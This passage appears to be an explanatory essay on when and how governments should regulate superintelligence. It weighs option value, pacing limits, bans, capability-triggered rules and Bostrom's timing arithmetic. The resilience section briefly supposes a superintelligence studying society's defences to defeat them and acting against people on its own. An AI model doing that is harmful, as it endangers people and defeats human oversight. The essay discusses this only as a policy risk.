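Amodei thinks AI companies and governments faced this dilemma in 2023 and 2024. People at Anthropic suspected that AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon, but they didn't know what form the danger would take or how to test for it.

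Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, think governments face a worse problem than the one Collingridge described. An article on the book's website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, argues that there is a strong chance nobody will know the date until governments can no longer do anything about it. Collingridge assumed that late correction was expensive, but on this view it would be impossible. That follows only if superintelligence arrives suddenly and is lethal. AI that became more dangerous over ten years would probably cause smaller disasters first that governments could learn from.

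### Option value

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the basic argument in 1974, using the example of land that nobody could restore once developed.

Suppose a government can dam a valley, and the dam would be worth $65 million. Left wild, the valley is equally likely to be worth $100 million or $20 million, so $60 million on average. A government that had to decide today would build the dam. But if a survey next year will establish the valley's value, and the delay reduces the dam's value to $60 million, the government can wait, then keep the valley if it is worth $100 million and build the dam if it isn't. That is worth $80 million on average, $15 million more than building now. If the government could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, it would have no need to wait.

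Both the harm from AI and the laws meant to prevent it can be hard to undo. Once people have copied a dangerous model or released a pathogen, no later law can reverse it, which is a reason to act early. But a law can also be hard to repeal, because companies organise themselves around it, agencies defend their budgets, and whoever benefits lobbies to keep it. Congress took seventy years to repeal the 1935 law on electricity holding companies. Someone who mainly fears a bad law becoming permanent therefore has a reason to wait for better information. In 2000 the economist Robert Pindyck described the same conflict in environmental policy.

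Legislators can limit how long a law lasts, for example by having it expire after five years unless they renew it, but they can't set an expiry date for a pathogen.

AI also differs from the valley in that it will change over the next year even if governments do nothing, because companies keep building it. So waiting keeps the legal options open but may close others, such as preventing a dangerous model from existing at all.

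### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a law takes three years from first draft to enforcement, and that superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving within three years and a 55% chance within four. A government that starts now has a 40% chance of being late, and waiting a year raises that to 55%.

Let *L* be the cost of being late and *B* the cost of a badly designed law. Suppose legislators who start now have a 60% chance of designing the law badly. If they wait a year, they learn more about AI and the chance falls to 30%. The expected costs are:

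$$\text{start now: } 0.40L + 0.60B$$

$$\text{wait a year: } 0.55L + 0.30B$$

Starting now does less expected harm than waiting if 0.15*L* is greater than 0.30*B*, which means being late must be more than twice as harmful as a bad law. If *L* is 100 and *B* is 30, the expected harm is 58 from starting now and 64 from waiting. If *B* is 60 instead, the figures are 76 and 73, so waiting is slightly better.

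The break-even point depends on how much the legislators learn:

| Chance of a badly designed law if they start now | If they wait a year | Start now if being late costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Nothing |
| 60% | 45% | 1 times a bad law |
| 60% | 30% | 2 times a bad law |
| 60% | 10% | 3.3 times a bad law |

Waiting has no benefit if legislators would learn nothing useful in the meantime, so a government that wants to wait should be able to say what it expects to learn.

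The forecast affects the break-even point only through the chance that superintelligence arrives in the fourth year, here 15 percentage points. If the chances were 4% within three years and 6% within four, the difference would be only 2 points, and being late would have to do 15 times as much harm as a bad law to justify starting now. The same is true if the chances are 90% and 92%, but then the law will almost certainly be late whenever the government starts, so the government needs a faster tool than legislation.

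Governments also have faster tools. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) recounts how the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. This required no new law, but it was a crude measure because Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone.

*L* should include only the harm that a law could have prevented. If superintelligence might kill everyone, and a timely law would lower that risk by a tenth, *L* should include only a tenth of the loss. Counting the whole loss would make it possible to justify almost any law by naming a large enough catastrophe.

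The example also assumes that the government must either start now or wait, but legislators could start now and rewrite the draft after a year. If the rewriting didn't delay the law, they would have a 40% chance of being late and a 30% chance of a bad design. With *L* at 100 and *B* at 60, the expected loss would be 58, well below that of either original choice. The case for starting work on a law now is therefore much stronger than the case for settling its details now.

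### Disclosure first, binding rules later

In its policy work from 2023 to 2026, Anthropic tried to act early without settling the details. As Amodei describes it, the company supported measures that would "preserve optionality" or help people see what was coming, such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and collecting data on how AI affected jobs. Developers would disclose their safety procedures and test results, and report serious incidents. Once the dangers were clearer, legislators could use this evidence to write narrower, binding rules.

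In June 2026 he decided that it was time for binding rules. He had become convinced that AI was now a matter of national security because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding security flaws.

This approach needs enough time between clear evidence and serious danger, and Amodei's estimates leave very little. He wrote in June that powerful AI would probably follow if AI kept improving at its established rate for another year or two, which means by about the middle of 2028. If legislators started work that month on a law that took three years to take effect, it would take effect in the middle of 2029. He also conceded that the first policy responses were at least a year behind the technology. In his defence, a detailed law from 2023 might have dealt with the wrong dangers, and companies would still be complying with it.

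Amodei has since proposed slowing the technology as well. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, he listed five elements for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of development overall.

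The limit on self-improvement would require a company to wait after training a new leading model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of 14 days. Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

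Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that reaching a critical level would take six more generations of models once AI starts improving itself. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, and even the legal version would add only 12 to 18 months. That might be enough to finish a safety test, but probably not to pass a law.

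### Resilience, and chances that disappear early

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy over decades, want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology* they recommend measures that would help however AI develops, including early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They also want software developers to use AI to find and fix security flaws before attackers do.

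They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands because they think this would create single points of failure. They also distrust policies that depend on estimating the chance of catastrophe, because nobody has a reliable way to do so.

Resilience is worth building even if the date is uncertain, because a hospital with secure computers is better off in any year. But it depends on people surviving the first failure and learning from it. A superintelligence trying to defeat society's defences might study all of them beforehand, and stronger passwords wouldn't help much. So resilience is a strong defence against hackers and terrorists who use AI as a tool, but a much weaker one against AI that acts against people on its own.

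William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought agree that some problems can wait, partly because a well-behaved superintelligence could help solve them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they focus on problems that arise before such help exists, and on solutions that work only if started early. For example, countries and companies might sign an agreement to share power while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. Once one of them has a clear lead, it has much less reason to sign.

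MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend spreading data centres and chip production across several democratic countries, removing rules that needlessly stop officials from using AI, and starting legal work on new subjects such as the rights of digital beings and ownership of resources in space.

To show how little time people would later have to think, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to reply to the Soviet leader. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

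However, acting early on these subjects faces the Collingridge dilemma. Nobody knows what digital beings will be like or whether they will have feelings, so a law on their rights could entrench a serious mistake. A treaty to spread power has to define what power consists of, and its drafters might divide up computer chips when robots turn out to matter more. Early work seems safer when it creates a procedure, such as a body that can decide later, than when it decides the substance.

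### A slowdown until 2040

The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence to gain time. In its scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. All AI research becomes public, so each country can see what the others are doing, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In an interview for Axios' *First look*, Daniel Kokotajlo said that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

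The plan argues for adopting something like it soon because it is unclear how much time remains. It estimated that companies would probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. A government that accepted the whole range would have to negotiate as though only one year might remain.

The agreement in the scenario now looks late, because some of the same people have since forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, two years before it. Publishing all research would let governments check on each other, but it would also help a secret project catch up, so the plan relies on governments finding any large hidden collection of chips.

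In Part 2, Amodei objects more generally that stopping or pausing AI is infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first and that companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a purely American slowdown can't be long enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China refused, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

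Lifland's arithmetic is probably right if safety work takes many years. If it takes six months, the United States might manage on its own, and a treaty that took five years to negotiate would be a distraction. So this disagreement is more about how hard the safety problem is than about China.

### Prohibition

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". The ban would end when those conditions are met rather than in a set year, so it could last five years or for ever.

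Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that the deadline for governments to act is the date when inspections stop working, which could be well before superintelligence or long after it. Building superintelligence currently requires an industrial process that governments can see. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, one company in the Netherlands makes the machines for printing them, and the data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite pictures to follow the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates. But as algorithms and chips improve, building superintelligence will take less equipment, and within a few years the process might be too small to monitor.

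Others have filled in parts of the plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while leaving people free to use existing safe AI. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, urges the United Kingdom to ban superintelligence at home and then recruit other countries.

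The improvement in algorithms that makes Miotti's case urgent also makes a ban harder to maintain. As dangerous systems came to need fewer chips, inspectors would have to go from monitoring a few dozen giant sites to monitoring ordinary office buildings, unless governments also restricted research on algorithms. The countries in the agreement would also need some way to stop a country that refused to join. Miotti mentions sanctions, export controls and intelligence work. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, goes further and accepts that members might have to use military force.

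### The cost of delay

Slowing or banning superintelligence would also delay whatever good it could do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to measure that loss in years of life. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation but would also be in danger without it.

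His simplest calculation offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when:

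$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research is reducing the risk. In a simplified version of his reasoning, a person with 40 years left on average has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any one year. If a launch today has a 20% risk of killing everyone, each person has an 80% chance of surviving it. Waiting a year improves that chance only if the risk falls below about 18%, because some people will die during the wait. If today's risk is 5%, a year of research has to cut it roughly in half.

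For most of the values Bostrom tries, the best delay is under ten years, and often it is zero. The case for an early launch is stronger when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, since they give less weight to the extra centuries of life. Overall, Bostrom advises moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before using it fully, but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

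In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. The calculation depends heavily on whom it counts. It includes only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Bostrom's own 2003 paper found that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile for a small reduction in risk. An introductory note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that the paper leaves out other important factors.

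Judging policies by average life expectancy is a problem even if we count only people alive today. A 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years gives the same average as a certainty that 97% of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to the second, so life expectancy can't be all that matters.

Still, Bostrom's point about the harm of waiting applies to any proposal for a long delay, but not to most other early policies. Requiring companies to report incidents, for example, would hardly delay any cures. Faster safety research shortens the best delay in many of his cases, so government funding for it could satisfy both him and some of his critics.

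### Rules that depend on ability instead of a date

A government can avoid choosing a date by tying its rules to what AI can do. Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on AI policy for years, called such rules "if-then commitments" in 2024, and several AI companies had already adopted their own. Each rule specifies an ability, a test for it and the safeguards a company must have once a model passes the test. For example, if a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, the company must protect the model from theft and block such requests before releasing it.

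The rule works equally well whether the ability appears in 2027 or 2045. Companies and their critics can also support it without agreeing on a forecast, because someone who thinks the ability is decades away expects the rule to impose no burden until then.

But a trigger doesn't remove the problem of lead time. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build and the dangerous ability doubles every four months. The ability will grow about 23-fold in that time, so the company has to start work when its models are at about one twenty-third of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every seven months, the company can start at about one sixth. It therefore still needs a forecast, but only for the next year or two, which forecasters have more experience with. Alternatively, the company could stop development at the trigger until the safeguard is ready. That needs no forecast, but the pause would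 be expensive, and companies would be tempted to argue about the test.

Altman and Brockman proposed a rule of this kind on 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It would set a series of limits on superintelligence, and a company would need enough safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman didn't say where to set it, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

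One suggested yardstick for AI progress is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. Researchers usually report its logarithm, the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and about 0.76 for the models that began to solve open mathematical problems. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely options. Much of the recent advance in AI therefore covers only a small part of the perplexity scale.

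A limit on perplexity has an advantage over the limits on computing power in some bills. Better algorithms gradually make a computing limit less effective, but they also lower perplexity, so a perplexity limit would still apply. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this point, though he isn't sure that perplexity is the right measure either.

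Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared limits but not a limit based on loss alone. Each company tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI isn't comparable to a loss of 0.76 at Anthropic. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, so a limit on loss would lead companies to put more effort into that stage, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

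Ivanov estimates that capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if his results for models that anyone can download also hold for the leading companies. He calls that assumption "far from given", and his data come from a period when companies had no reason to work around a cap.

Companies could make their results comparable by agreeing on one public set of test questions, but some might then train their models on it. A secret set kept by an independent body would be better. The limit would probably also need several measures, including direct tests of dangerous abilities, and evaluators inside the companies to check for cheating. All of this takes time to build, and the work can start without a date for superintelligence.

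### Which policies suit both a near and a distant date?

A government that can't tell whether superintelligence will arrive in 2028 or 2045 can look for policies that it would be glad to have in either case:

| Policy | If superintelligence arrives in 2028 | If it arrives in 2045 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Defences against hacking and engineered pathogens | Useful immediately, against AI that already exists | Still useful, with time to finish the work |
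| Incident reporting and technical experts in government | Officials get some warning | Legislators get years of evidence |
| Research on how to verify a treaty | Perhaps too late, but any treaty would need it | A treaty stays possible at little cost |
| Extra benefits that start when job losses reach a threshold | Valuable if legislators have passed the law by then | No payments until people need them |
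| Safety rules tied to abilities, with a date for renewal | In force if legislators hurry | Little cost until models reach the trigger |
| Detailed, permanent standards for today's models | Perhaps in time, but may miss the main danger | Obsolete for most of their life |
| A long international slowdown or a ban | Valuable if the danger is great, but very hard to arrange in time | Years of inspections before there is much to prevent |
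| Waiting for clear evidence | Late | Sensible for harm that people can repair |

The first five policies do reasonably well in both columns. They cost little compared with the harm they might prevent, legislators can undo them, and several would be worth having even if nobody ever built superintelligence. Research on verification is perhaps the most neglected. It has option value in almost the sense Arrow and Fisher meant. It commits nobody to a treaty, but without it, a government that decided in 2029 to seek one would have to spend the first years working out how to do inspections.

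Permanent standards do badly whether superintelligence is near or far away, but legislators can fix much of that by adding an expiry date. A wealth fund is harder to judge. It would gain most by buying shares before AI companies grew, but if superintelligence is far away, it could lose money on companies that fail.

Governments can't judge a slowdown or a ban by the date alone, because the size of the risk matters too. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone should want one even if the chance of an early arrival is small. If they instead put the risk at 1% and accept Bostrom's figures, they shouldn't want a long one in any year. The effect of a ban also depends on how it defines superintelligence. A ban that covered only systems far beyond human ability would do almost no harm while nobody could build them, but a looser one might forbid AI that people already use.

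Choosing only policies that suit every date can also be a mistake. In the 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher lists errors in planning under uncertainty. They include treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual, and choosing a plan that minimises regret rather than one that does the most good. For example, a direct line between the American and Chinese officials who would handle an emergency helps only if superintelligence arrives by 2028, so it does nothing in the second column of the table. It might still be one of the best things a government could do this year, because it costs very little and nobody could set it up during an emergency.
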